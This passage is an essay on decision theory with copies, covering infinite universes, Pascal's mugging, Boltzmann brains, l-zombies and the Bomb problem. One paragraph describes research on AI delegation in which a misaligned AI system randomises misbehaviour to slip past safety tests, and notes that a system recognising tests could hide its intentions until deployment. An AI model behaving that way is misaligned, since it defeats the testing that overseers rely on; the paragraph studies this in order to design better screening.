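According to some cosmological theories, the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many copies of each of us. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* discusses the worry that our decisions would then be insignificant. Whatever a novelist does, infinitely many of her copies will finish their books and infinitely many will not. If there are infinitely many goldfinches, donating to a bird charity does not seem to increase their number.

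An agent that chooses the output of a deterministic algorithm can reject part of this, because exact copies of the novelist that all run the same algorithm on the same input either all finish or all give up. The infinite totals are harder to deal with. Infinitely many inert copies cause no difficulty if each adds exactly nothing to the total, but if each adds the same small positive amount, C(*w*) is infinite. Then 5 + C(*w*) and 0 + C(*w*) are both infinite, and the agent has no reason to press the button. If the agent also thinks the universe might be infinitely bad, its expected utility contains ∞ − ∞, which, as *Surreal Decisions* (2021) notes, has no well-defined value.

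One remedy, described in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, is to compare two outcomes one individual at a time and then sum the differences. An inert copy has the same value under both policies, so its difference is zero. The robot's owner gains $5, so the sum is $5 however many inert copies there are.

Adding up a choice's effects works if the choice affects only finitely many individuals, but an updateless agent in an infinite universe may control infinitely many robots. Suppose half the policy's effects come from left-hand buttons that earn $5 and half from right-hand buttons that cost $8, and the camera pictures are all identical. If we add the buttons in pairs, one left and one right, each pair loses $3 and pressing looks infinitely bad. If we add two left buttons for every right one, each group gains $2 and pressing looks infinitely good. Both orders include every button, because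 we never run out of either kind. Inert copies still contribute nothing, but the effects of the other copies no longer have a definite sum.

*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities that get larger when we add 5 to them. They let an agent track a finite gain in an infinite world. But rearranging infinitely many terms can still change the value, and the paper says the theory needs substantial further development before it could work in a physically realistic universe.

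*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) ranks options by *stochastic dominance* instead of expected utility. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Suppose the passenger on the train is 99% sure that the universe is infinitely good whatever she does, and gives a 1% chance to a finite world where the buttons work. Both buttons have infinite expected utility. But "eject" is certain to give an outcome worth at least 100, while "self-destruct" gives only a 99% chance of one and has no better chance of reaching any other level. She should therefore eject. The method needs only some probability that the world is finite, but it doesn't help someone who is certain that the total is infinite.

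### Improbable worlds with enormous stakes

After the constants cancel, each world counts in proportion to its probability multiplied by the difference the choice makes there. This favours worlds where the agent has great influence, even very unlikely ones. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the self-destruct button on the train would also save a trillion people, each of whose lives is worth 100. That chance adds 100,000 to the value of self-destructing, whereas ejecting is worth only 50 even when the buttons have a 50% chance of working. The passenger should then self-destruct, even though most people would dismiss such a small chance.

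Tomasik accepts a mild version of this. In one of his examples, a biased coin lands heads with probability *Q*. Heads creates one copy of a person and tails creates two, and each copy gains one unit of utility if it guesses the coin correctly. Someone who cares equally about all her copies should guess heads only if *Q* is above 2/3, because a correct guess of tails produces two units of utility instead of one. If tails created a million copies, *Q* would have to be above 99.9999%. Tomasik concludes that we should act as if the universe is very large, even if we don't believe it is, because our choices would have more impact if it were.

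Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the paper on functional decision theory, finds the general problem much more serious. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), a stranger claims to control a simulated universe and offers to save a googolplex of lives for $5. A googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. A common way to set prior probabilities is to halve a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it, so a 20-bit hypothesis gets about one chance in a million. But a googolplex takes few bits to define, and its size far outweighs the penalty for them. Much larger numbers also have short definitions, so the sum in the agent's expected utility never settles on a value. Yudkowsky also rejects the reply that the stranger might just as easily kill that many people. The two chances would have to match almost perfectly to cancel, and he sees no reason why they would.

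Dropping inert copies does not create this problem, because an agent that kept them all in its sum would find the same differences between policies and pay the stranger for the same reason.

### The leverage penalty

One possible solution is to give a hypothesis a lower prior probability the more people it would allow the agent to affect. Yudkowsky calls this a *leverage penalty* and takes its reasoning from the economist Robin Hanson. Only a few people can each be solely responsible for the fate of *X* others, so an agent picked at random has roughly a 1/*X* chance, or a small multiple of that, of being one of them. Multiplying this probability by the *X* lives at stake gives a modest number however large *X* is.

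The penalty seems to make some true claims impossible to believe. Even if the stranger tore open the sky to prove his powers, a person would need about a googol bits of evidence to overcome a prior of one in a googolplex. That is far more than her senses could deliver, so she would have to keep insisting that he was lying. A physicist would likewise have to reject a simple, well-tested theory of dark energy if it implied that our descendants could number a googolplex.

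Yudkowsky shows that the penalty is harmless at more ordinary scales. He supposes that the reachable universe could support around 10^80 centuries of life and that its future depends on the hundred billion or so humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being in such a position is about 10^−68, but 226 bits of evidence are enough to overcome that, and a person gets far more than 226 bits by looking around a room.

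Even with the penalty, she might accept the stranger's offer. If the hole in the sky is a billion times likelier when he is honest than when he is lying, the probability that he is honest rises from 1/*X* to a billion/*X*. The expected benefit of paying is then a billion lives, whatever the value of *X*, so she hands over the $5. Yudkowsky finds this reasoning suspiciously clever, because she pays while still almost certain that the stranger is lying. He thinks he would instead conclude that his prior had been wrong, though he admits that this is not strictly consistent with the rules of probability.

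The leverage penalty alone also does not make the sum converge. If the chance of saving *X* lives is 1/*X*, every value of *X* adds one expected life, and there are infinitely many values. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty. He first called the problem semi-open and later changed this to "wide-open". *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends a similar penalty on large utilities as the most promising way to justify refusing the stranger, but concedes that some long-shot gambles would remain.

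Hanson's reasoning is awkward for an updateless agent. Yudkowsky observes that Boltzmann brains should be far more common than people who can really affect such huge numbers of others, so almost everyone who seems to have that power is hallucinating. But an updateless agent chooses one policy for all its copies, without asking which copy it is. In a world with one person who can save *X* lives and any number of Boltzmann brains that only imagine the offer, a policy of paying saves *X* lives and costs $5. The brains' choices have no effect under any policy, so the brains don't reduce the stakes. Victims of ordinary swindlers do reduce them, because each victim loses real money under the same policy.

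An updateless agent that wants a leverage penalty must therefore build it into the prior P(*w*) or the utility U(*w*, *p*). Yudkowsky sketches one way to do this. In his sketch, each possible universe has an amount of reality that depends on its simplicity, and everything in it shares that amount. Each of *X* people then has at most 1/*X* of it, so saving all of them can never count for more than the universe as a whole. He calls the shared quantity "magical reality fluid", a deliberately silly name he chose because he is still confused about it.

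## Copies whose own experiences matter

An inert copy can be ignored in the decision only if its experiences are the same whatever the algorithm returns, or if the agent doesn't care about them. Suppose the algorithm is a person's way of thinking, and she is choosing between cheering herself up and brooding. A Boltzmann brain that runs the same algorithm makes the same choice. That choice changes nothing around the brain, but it may affect whether the brain spends its few seconds happy or miserable. If she cares about such brains, each can have a decision weight above zero, and there could be a great many of them.

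In *Boltzmann brain decision theory*, Stuart Armstrong asks whether a person with many Boltzmann brain copies has a duty to be as happy as possible. He points out that even if people can't become happy by mental effort, they can certainly make themselves sad, so they could at least avoid that.

### Two ways to count the brains

Armstrong divides what the agent wants into happiness, H, and everything else she values, U. If she follows causal decision theory, the only brains that matter to her are exact copies, because she might be one of them. The value of an action *a* is then

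P(brain) × [U(brain, *a*) + H(brain, *a*)] + [1 − P(brain)] × [U(*a*) + H(*a*)].

P(brain) is the probability that she is a Boltzmann brain at this moment. U(*a*) and H(*a*) are the amounts of U and H she can expect if she is an ordinary person and does *a*. U(brain, *a*) and H(brain, *a*) are the corresponding amounts if she is a brain. A brain that lasts ten seconds or less can do almost nothing for her other goals, so Armstrong drops U(brain, *a*).

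Suppose cheering herself up lowers U by 5 units, because she neglects some useful work, and raises H by 1 unit. Brooding counts as zero on both scales. If she gives a 1% chance to being a brain, cheering up is worth 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (−5 + 1), or −3.95, so she should get on with her work. Cheering up would be the better choice only if the chance were above 80%.

Armstrong's second formula is for an agent who follows functional decision theory and cares about everyone's happiness equally:

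U(*a*) + H(*a*) + Σ P(*b*) × H(*b*, *a*), summed over all brains *b* that do *a* if and only if she does.

Here P(*b*) is the probability that brain *b* exists, not the probability that she is *b*. H(*b*, *a*) is the happiness of *b* if it does *a*. The full version also includes each brain's effect on U, which Armstrong again drops because it is negligible. The brains in the sum don't have to be exact copies of her, as long as they make this decision the same way she does.

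If she expects 100 such brains and each gains 1 unit of happiness, cheering up is now worth −5 + 1 + 100, or 96. The 100 is an average, so it could come from a one-in-a-million chance of a hundred million brains. The total would still be 96 if she were certain she was not a brain herself. Cheering up is worthwhile whenever she expects more than four brains. If she cared about each brain's happiness a fiftieth as much as her own, the brains would add 2 instead of 100, and she would go back to work.

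A universe that lasts forever might contain infinitely many of these brains. Their total happiness would then outweigh any finite loss, so it is important to know which brains to count.

### Brains that dissolve too soon

Armstrong sets two conditions. First, the brain must last about a second or more, because one that makes a single decision and vanishes has no time to benefit from it. Second, the decision must cause what the brain experiences next. For example, deciding to be happy doesn't help a brain if random forces cause it pain a moment later.

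Most Boltzmann brains probably fail at least one of these conditions. In Armstrong's rough estimate, the chance that a quantum fluctuation produces a one-kilogram object lasting *t* seconds is about e^(−10^51 × *t*). By this formula, a brain that lasts two seconds is exactly as improbable as two unrelated brains that last one second each. Armstrong infers that a long-lived brain formed this way is a series of separate moments that happen to fit together, and that earlier moments do not cause later ones. He is less sure of this than he is that such brains are very short-lived.

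A brain might also form as a solid object in the nearly empty space of a universe that expands forever. It would obey ordinary cause and effect, but such brains are far rarer, and Armstrong thinks one second is a generous estimate of how long an unprotected one would survive the cold. He first argued that most experiences of this type would belong to long-lived minds, since a fluctuation could also produce a computer and a power supply. A commenter pointed out that each extra kilogram makes an object rarer by a factor of about e^(10^69), so a kilogram of life support would have to prolong a brain's life by that factor to make up for the added rarity. Armstrong accepted the correction.

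Yudkowsky adds in *A relatively brief explanation of Boltzmann Brains* that most of these brains would experience chaos. Even a brain whose experience is orderly now will usually experience chaos within moments. A brain that starts out just like the person choosing whether to brood will therefore probably see chaos next, whatever it chooses.

It is also possible that no such brains form in empty space. *Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum* (2015) argues that, on the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, an endlessly expanding universe can settle into a state in which nothing changes, but only if the mathematical space of its quantum states has infinitely many dimensions. An agent who is 99.9% sure the argument is right still can't ignore the brains if she cares about all of them equally, because a thousandth of a vast number may be far more than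 four.

### The letter about termites

Armstrong also raises a more basic objection. Suppose 100 brains form by chance, 50 happy and 50 sad. If the person is happy, the happy brains are her copies, and if she is sad, the sad ones are. But 50 brains are happy either way, so her mood doesn't improve any brain's life. Armstrong considers it a standard error of evidential decision theory to think otherwise, and he compares it to paying up in the XOR blackmail problem.

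"XOR" is a logician's term for "exactly one of the two". In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares give, a woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and works out how she would respond to a certain letter. The letter asks for $1,000, and the predictor sends it only if exactly one of these statements is true:

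- She has no termites and will pay on receiving the letter.
- She has termites and will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains all this. (In *Termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the usual name, because this is not what people normally mean by blackmail.)

Under EDT, she should pay once she has the letter, because paying would show that she has no termites. Suppose that one house in a hundred has termites. Someone who would pay loses $1,000,000 in 1% of cases, when no letter comes, and $1,000 in the other 99%. That is an average loss of $10,990, compared with $10,000 for someone who would refuse. Payers have termites just as often as refusers do, and they also give money to the predictor. Under both CDT and FDT, she should refuse. Under FDT, her choice affects whether the letter arrives but not whether she has termites.

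Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a similar case without an exotic predictor. Kidnappers toss a coin to decide whether to torture a man called John. He then sees a coloured light in each of two rounds and forgets the first round before the second. The light is red 90% of the time if the kidnappers are going to torture him and 10% of the time if they are not. Whenever it is red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin. If John is someone who refuses, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, the light he sees might be the rigged one, so the chance is lower. EDT tells him to pay, although all he buys is a less informative light. (The calculation depends on a disputed view of how John should reason when he doesn't know which round it is.)

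Isaacs and Levinstein explain FDT's answer by dividing the world into what is upstream and downstream of the agent's decision procedure. An FDT agent holds everything upstream fixed, including the coin and the termites. Armstrong's objection works if a Boltzmann brain's happiness is also upstream.

### Matching an output and depending on it

When two calculators work out the same sum, both of their outputs depend on it. Yudkowsky and Soares note that this holds even if humans and aliens built the calculators independently on different sides of the universe. The output of a calculator that formed by chance and worked for a few seconds would also depend on the sum. But if a screen formed with the right digits already on it, the digits would match the result without depending on the sum.

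A Boltzmann brain's initial arrangement, including its mood and memories, matches a person's by accident, but what it works out afterwards depends on her algorithm, provided that its structure really does produce each state from the last. Suppose 100 brains form with the structure she has just before she chooses whether to cheer up or brood, and each lasts long enough to choose and feel the result. All 100 will do whichever her algorithm returns. The number of brains doesn't depend on her decision, but their mood a few seconds later does, so Armstrong's objection fails for these brains. It succeeds for brains that form already happy, and for a series of unconnected moments that just looks like a decision followed by happiness. His two conditions exclude most brains of the latter kinds, so they also help to separate brains that depend on the algorithm from those that only match it.

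This helps to explain some of Armstrong's advice. He says that becoming happier in general, becoming more altruistic or learning to cheer up more easily would do nothing for Boltzmann brains. Each of these alters the person's own structure, and so changes which brains share it. In his view, a person should make herself happy for the brains' sake only while she is thinking about this problem and applying updateless or functional decision theory to it.

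A commenter replies that an altruist who follows FDT should always think happy thoughts. The commenter concedes that some brains will make each possible choice, but argues that simpler algorithms have more copies and that a person's algorithm is probably one of the simpler ones, so the altruist's choice would affect the largest group of brains. For example, 90 brains might run her algorithm while 10 run a more complicated one that always returns "brood". If her algorithm returns "cheer up", 90 brains are happy, and otherwise none are. Armstrong had argued that how often a brain forms depends far more on its mass than on the details of its arrangement. The commenter answers that some arrangements could still be more common among brains of the same mass.

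But unequal numbers don't settle whether the brains depend on her choice. If they do, she can help them even if they are the smaller group, and the size of the group determines how much her choice is worth. If 90 brains form already happy and 10 form already sad, she cannot help any of them, and brooding would only make her resemble the 10.

The commenter has a better case about when to think happy thoughts, and is closer to the truth about ideal agents. An ideal updateless agent works out the best policy whatever its input, so it would think of the brains even while washing the dishes, and so would any brain that shared its state at that moment. A person washing the dishes usually runs no such calculation, and neither do the brains that share her state. A resolution she made last week doesn't help, because it is now part of her structure. Armstrong's advice is therefore reasonable for people.

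All this assumes there is a fact about which brains run her algorithm. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, denies that there is. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where an ordinary one would not. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the minus sign means "positive" in that country, and different algorithms if it means "negative". MacAskill thinks nothing about the machines themselves settles which algorithm they run. He adds that if some part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as an agent's algorithm, then under FDT the agent would have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined a different choice.

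Requiring each part of a process to respond correctly to other inputs rules out many accidental matches, but perhaps not all. At least where happiness is concerned, the agent doesn't need to settle what the symbols mean. If a brain has reversed wiring, so that it becomes miserable when her algorithm returns "cheer up", she should count its misery against cheering up, whether or not it is running "the same" algorithm. She still has to judge what the brain would have felt if the algorithm had returned something else. That requires reasoning about logical impossibilities, which is an open problem for FDT and the subject of Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*.

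### An hour of exercise or an hour of chocolate

A happy thought takes a second, but many pleasures take longer. In the earlier example, an hour of lifting weights was worth 10 to a copy that survived the hour, while an hour of eating chocolate was worth 1 to any copy. A brain that dissolves after a second gains nothing from either option, because it doesn't last long enough to eat any chocolate or finish the hour of lifting.

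The commenters on *Anthropics made easy?* disagree about whether any Boltzmann brain would last the hour. One thinks that surviving for more than a microsecond is strong evidence of not being one, so anyone who has time to choose should lift the weights. Another replies that in a sufficiently disordered universe, a brain that lasts an hour is still more likely than a whole Earth. A third thinks an hour of continuous coincidences is less likely than a single coincidence that creates a habitable place. The second commenter then suggests that the most likely hour-long brain is one connected to a simulator that also formed by chance. Such a brain could satisfy both of Armstrong's conditions, since the simulator might deliver the taste of chocolate to a brain that chose it.

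Suppose that one ordinary person will survive the hour. A fair coin was tossed, and she has 99 hour-long copies if it landed tails and none if it landed heads. Any copies dissolve when the hour ends. Nobody else exists, and she and any copies all make the same choice. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, distinguishes four kinds of values that identical copies might have, and what she should do here depends on which kind she has.

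| What she values | Value of lifting weights | Value of eating chocolate | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total happiness of all copies | 10 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 100 = 50.5 | Chocolate |
| The average happiness of all copies | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0.1 = 5.05 | 1 | Weights |
| Her own happiness | 10 × the chance that she is the survivor | 1 | Weights, if that chance is above 10% |
| A long-term cause | Whatever her fitness adds to the cause | 0 | Weights |

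The two altruists disagree because of the world where the coin landed tails. An hour of chocolate there adds 100 units to the total but only 1 to the average. If they knew how the coin had landed, both would choose weights after heads and chocolate after tails.

The selfish agent needs to know how likely she is to be the survivor, which is a question about belief. Armstrong also thinks that selfishness is not clearly defined for someone with copies. One version follows a person's psychology and another follows her body, and the two can recommend different decisions. Even copies with identical minds can want different outcomes if each wants everything for herself. Armstrong says that someone waking on Monday might not give up a chocolate so that her copy on Tuesday could have three.

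An agent devoted to a long-term cause lifts the weights no matter how many copies dissolve, because she treats her own pleasure as secondary. Armstrong's examples include enhancing shareholder value and awaiting the Messiah. A commenter worries that people who thought they were Boltzmann brains would care only about themselves and the present, even if they could press a button to save 10^40 lives. A selfish agent who thought she was almost certainly a brain would indeed ignore the button if pressing it meant missing the chocolate. So would someone who wanted to maximise total happiness, if enough brains were enjoying the chocolate, probably far more than 10^40. But someone whose cause is the survival of civilisation would press it, because the brains' hour of pleasure does nothing for that cause.

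## Copies that matter because someone predicts them

An unlinked copy can matter even if it has no experiences that anyone cares about, because somebody else may read its output. Suppose the predictor in the five-copy example runs the press program the day before the robot does, and pays the owner $100 if the program returns *do not press*. If the program returns *press*, the owner gains $5 through the robot but forgoes the predictor's $100. The predictor's computer can't press anything, but it has twenty times the robot's decision weight, so the program should return *do not press*.

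A tester reads outputs in much the same way. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, consider someone who wants to delegate a task to an AI system whose goals may conflict with hers. She cannot punish it or limit its options, but she can run it in simulations of the task and prevent it from knowing whether a run is a test. Only she sees the output of a test run. Suppose the system gains 10 units if it misbehaves on the real task and 1 if it does the task properly, and she never deploys it if it misbehaves in a test. A system that always misbehaves fails the first test and gains nothing. If it misbehaves at random with probability *q* on each run and faces one test, its expected gain is (1 − *q*) × (1 + 9*q*), which is highest, at about 2.8, when *q* is 4/9. With nine or more tests, its best policy is never to misbehave. Chen and colleagues find that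 with enough tests she can screen out such systems, or discipline them, as reliably as she likes. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) points out that safety testing relies on the system not knowing whether it is being tested, because a system that recognised the tests could hide its intentions until deployment.

### Predicting without simulating

The predictor may not need to run the program. Yudkowsky and Soares allow her model of the agent to be a simulation, notes on scratch paper or a mental image. Suppose the press program deliberates for an hour, but its last line changes the answer to *do not press* whenever the picture shows a hospital. A predictor who reads that line knows the answer for every hospital picture without running the deliberation, but her payment still depends on what the program would return.

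A predictor's guess can be reliable without depending on the agent's algorithm. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two. MacAskill argues that most ways of predicting people are like this. If so, FDT would recommend taking both boxes in most versions of the problem, although the appeal of taking one box was a large part of the case for the theory.

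Abram Demski, who works on updateless theories, replies in the comments that it isn't clear one should take one box when the prediction is so crude. Suppose one Scot in ten grew up with a fairy tale that influences this choice. If one of them chose differently, the others might too, but a tenth of the nation may be too few to change the forecast. Demski's reply amounts to the same test as for an inert copy, which is whether the forecast would have been different if the algorithm's output had been different. A guess based on nationality alone mostly fails this test, but a guess based on what someone has written about similar choices does better, because the same way of thinking produces both the writing and the choice.

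In a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit, the copy that matters may never run. A woman is dying in the desert, which she counts as a loss of $1,000,000. A driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the promise but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Someone who would pay loses $10,990 on average, and someone who would refuse loses $990,000. A refuser usually dies in the desert because the driver detects that her algorithm would choose not to pay once she was safe in the city, even though she never gets there to make that choice.

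### Programs that nobody runs

Benja Fallenstein uses the term "l-zombie", short for "logical zombie", for a copy of a person that is never run. It is a program that would compute that person's thoughts if anybody ran it. The name alludes to the philosopher's zombie, a body that behaves like a person but has no consciousness. Fallenstein assumes for the sake of argument that a program has to run physically before there are any experiences. Nobody needs to have written the program down, since it exists in the same sense as a number does. Fallenstein doubts that there are any l-zombies, because the universe is probably large enough to contain every possible human brain, but thinks we can't be certain of this.

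In a small universe, most possible people would be l-zombies. If somebody ran an l-zombie's program, the l-zombie would say, "I have conscious experiences, so I can't be an l-zombie," just as real people do. If the remark is therefore no evidence of being real, a person in a small universe should conclude that she is almost certainly an l-zombie.

Fallenstein avoids this conclusion by asking what would happen if everyone accepted the remark. The people who physically exist would be right, and although the l-zombies would be wrong, nobody would experience their mistaken thoughts, so the mistake does no harm. An l-zombie's decisions are usually harmless too, because if it would decide to jump off a bridge, nobody actually jumps.

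Some commenters object that a program that never runs doesn't conclude anything, and that a predictor who works out its answer must have run it. One of them compares this to a man who says he has no JavaScript interpreter on his computer, only software that determines what each program would output if something ran it. Others reply that one can sometimes prove, without following a program's steps, that it will never stop. The objection is right about a predictor who goes through every step, because she has made an ordinary unlinked copy, but it doesn't apply to one who reads the line about hospitals.

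### One chance in a thousand

A copy that is never run can still do harm when somebody acts on a prediction of what it would do. In Fallenstein's example, the reliable predictor Omega has tossed a coin with a 1/1000 chance of heads. It tells a person that the coin landed heads and asks her to choose between "create" and "destroy". If she says "create", Omega will build a superintelligent AI that looks after humanity. If she says "destroy", it will wipe humanity out.

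Before the toss, Omega predicted what she would say on hearing "heads". If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have done the opposite of what it predicted she would ask for. Assuming the prediction is correct, the two policies compare as follows.

| Her answer on hearing "heads" | If heads (probability 0.001) | If tails (probability 0.999) | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Destroy" | Humanity dies | Humanity survives | 0.999 |
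| "Create" | Humanity survives | Humanity dies | 0.001 |

After tails, nobody hears Omega announce heads. If Omega made its prediction without a simulation, the person who would hear that announcement never runs in the tails world, and so is an l-zombie there. Yet this l-zombie accounts for nearly all the weight in the decision. Compared with saying "create", saying "destroy" lowers humanity's chance of survival by 0.001 through the person who actually hears "heads" and raises it by 0.999 through the l-zombie.

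An agent that counted only copies with actuators would consider only the loss of 0.001, so it would say "create", and humanity would have one chance in a thousand. That rule gives the wrong weights by UDT's own standard, which is expected utility under the prior. Counting every copy that physically runs would not correct the weights, because no copy in the tails world runs on this input.

Fallenstein adapted the example from the $100 puzzle in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), which Dai used to illustrate updatelessness. A commenter there adds a rival being, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* to pay Omega. Refusing is then the better policy if meeting No-mega is more than about half as likely as meeting Omega. We can imagine a predictor that rewards almost any answer, so an agent should give weight to a never-run copy only in proportion to the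 probability that someone is actually predicting it.

Fallenstein thinks the person who says "destroy" should be deeply sad rather than glad that she has probably saved humanity. Anyone who actually hears "heads" and gives that answer is about to die with everyone else, and the version of her whose answer saves humanity isn't there to feel glad. She should still base her choice on the prior, even though her feelings should depend on where she is.

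### The purple star

In 2010, Fallenstein had thought that the only reason to say "destroy" was that a person who expected to face this choice would want to turn herself into someone who gives that answer. Fallenstein changed the story so that this reason would not apply. In the new version, Omega tossed the coin a million years ago, and tails would also have turned the star Alpha Centauri purple. Everyone has always known that the star isn't purple, so the person would not have gained by committing herself to "destroy" at any time in her life. Fallenstein concluded that the person should say "create".

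Fallenstein later thought "destroy" was probably right here too. If the coin had landed tails, nobody would have grown up remembering an ordinary Alpha Centauri, but Omega could still have predicted what someone with those memories would say. Her algorithm gives one answer to that input, and Omega's treatment of humanity depends on that answer whichever way the coin lands, so the star's colour doesn't change the figures in the table.

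*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) defends a principle that supports Fallenstein's earlier answer: a loss that looks certain from a standpoint before the evidence arrived is irrelevant to someone who never occupied that standpoint. No human has ever been unsure whether Alpha Centauri is purple. This is a serious objection to basing UDT on promises that people would have wanted to make. A defender of UDT has to say that the prior should guide a choice even if nobody ever held it as a belief.

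A possible compromise is to keep the prior but ignore any world in which the instance making the decision never runs. Fallenstein rejects this with an example that works just as well with mild stakes. By 2100, humanity has either flourished, worth 1,000,000, or died out, worth 0, with equal probability. Omega wakes a woman who has been in suspension since 2014. It hands her a button only if humanity flourished and it predicted that she would press it, or humanity died out and it predicted that she wouldn't. If she presses the button, she loses 1 unit and nothing else happens.

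Under the compromise, she evaluates a policy of pressing by counting only the flourishing world, for a total of ½ × 999,999, and a policy of not pressing by counting only the world where humanity died out, for a total of 0. She therefore presses, even though pressing can't save humanity. The ordinary updateless formula includes both worlds under both policies, so humanity's fate adds the same amount to each total, and pressing only loses her half a unit on average. This problem has the same structure as the letter about termites, with extinction in place of the termites.

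### The bomb in the left-hand box

Critics of FDT think that weighing outcomes in worlds one can already rule out leads to disaster. In MacAskill's best-known example, the last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty and costs her $100. A long-dead predictor, who makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right box. The predictor left a note saying that she would take the right box.

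FDT recommends taking the left box. If burning to death is as bad as losing *D* dollars, a policy of taking the left box costs *D*/10^24 dollars on average and one of taking the right box costs almost exactly $100, so left is the better policy unless *D* is more than 10^26. But the woman can see the bomb. MacAskill proposes the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who is certain what each option will bring should take the one with the best result. CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100.

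Schwarz makes a similar complaint about a man who can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. FDT tells him to refuse, because blackmailers rarely target people who refuse. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," Schwarz writes, and he calls the recommendation insane.

Wei Dai, commenting on MacAskill's essay, points out that the essay doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If the simulation saw an empty left box, it would have taken that box, so the real bomb must be the result of a rare mistake. The forecast then doesn't depend on what she does when she sees a bomb, and UDT also implies that she should take the right box. The theories give different answers only if the simulation saw a bomb too.

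*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) removes the ambiguity with a version in which the predictor forecasts what she would do on seeing a bomb, possibly without simulating her. If her policy is to take the left box, that box is almost always empty, and the woman who sees a bomb is almost always a never-run copy. As in Fallenstein's coin toss, the person who really faces the choice is in a very unlikely world, and she accepts a terrible outcome for the sake of a benefit in the likely one. Bomb is so much harder to accept because the benefit is only $100.

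### Policies chosen in advance

The usual defence considers the woman's position before the predictor makes a forecast. She would then gladly bind herself to take the left box, since this saves $100 and the chance of burning is negligible. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one were bound. Demski compares the woman to a gambler who accepts a bet at excellent odds and loses, which doesn't show that the bet was foolish. In Demski's view, a decision problem should include an account of how people come to face it, and most people who would take the left box never see a bomb.

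Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give the wish to bind oneself. In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued that it doesn't count against a decision rule if the rule leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) argues that this claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it.

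MacAskill would instead judge people and acts separately. It may be best to *be* someone who cooperates or keeps promises, even if keeping a particular promise is a mistake. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* objects that this fails in situations nobody anticipated, including some where the coin could only have landed one way. It proposes a general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. This produces the same acts as FDT, but without the claim that burning to death is rational when the time comes. In its example, the agent weeps and tries to take the safe box, but finds that she can't betray her past self.

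*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) suggests why such choices look irrational. When predictors respond to what someone would do in circumstances that may never arise, a decision problem becomes more like a game. Bomb is then a version of the old question of whether to pay a blackmailer. A policy of refusing deters most blackmailers, but on the rare occasion when one makes the threat anyway, refusing leaves the victim worse off than paying would.

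Anyone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs must apply it to the other cases too. A woman who has reached the city is certain that paying the driver will cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing. She should keep the money, and drivers will usually leave people like her in the desert. By the same principle, someone who hears "heads" should say "create", although this policy gives humanity one chance in a thousand. Schwarz points out that any comparison of how well people do depends on whom we count: among people who already face a blackmailer, those who pay do better than those who refuse.

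Defenders of FDT and UDT have to accept that their agent may burn to death when she could pay $100 to survive, and they have to give up a common kind of selfishness. Dai imagines someone who sees the bomb and reasons that if she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, and if she is real, the left box will kill her. UDT cannot represent what she wants, because it ranks complete histories of the world without marking any person in them as "me". Dai thinks human values plausibly include this selfishness, and doesn't know how to answer someone who has it and never made a binding commitment.

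FDT can also harm its followers in cases that don't involve rare errors. Schwarz describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable but is glad to exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. Every follower of FDT in his position has a miserable life, whereas a son who follows CDT can decline to have children and still exist. An updateless agent would answer that this comparison leaves out all the sons who were never born. Schwarz grants that neither side can prove its verdict about blackmail from neutral premises.

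## How likely one is to be an inert copy, and what follows

An updateless agent doesn't need to know which copy it is, because it chooses one policy for all of them. But people normally form beliefs before they act. If, as some cosmological theories seem to imply, the universe produces vast numbers of Boltzmann brains with exactly the thoughts a woman is having now, it seems she should expect to be one of them. Her degree of belief about which of several observers she is, her *self-locating credence*, differs from a copy's decision weight. An agent that confuses the two may accept a losing bet because of copies that have no effect on the payout.

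### The argument that one is probably a Boltzmann brain

Dogramaci (2019), in *Does my total evidence support that I'm a Boltzmann Brain?*, divides the argument into two steps. The first is that decent scientific evidence supports a universe that will contain a vast number of minds with experiences exactly like one's own, all but one of them Boltzmann brains. The second is the statistical rule that if nearly all things of some kind have a feature, one should be nearly certain that a given thing of that kind has it. Together they imply that a person should be about as confident that she is a Boltzmann brain as that the cosmology is right.

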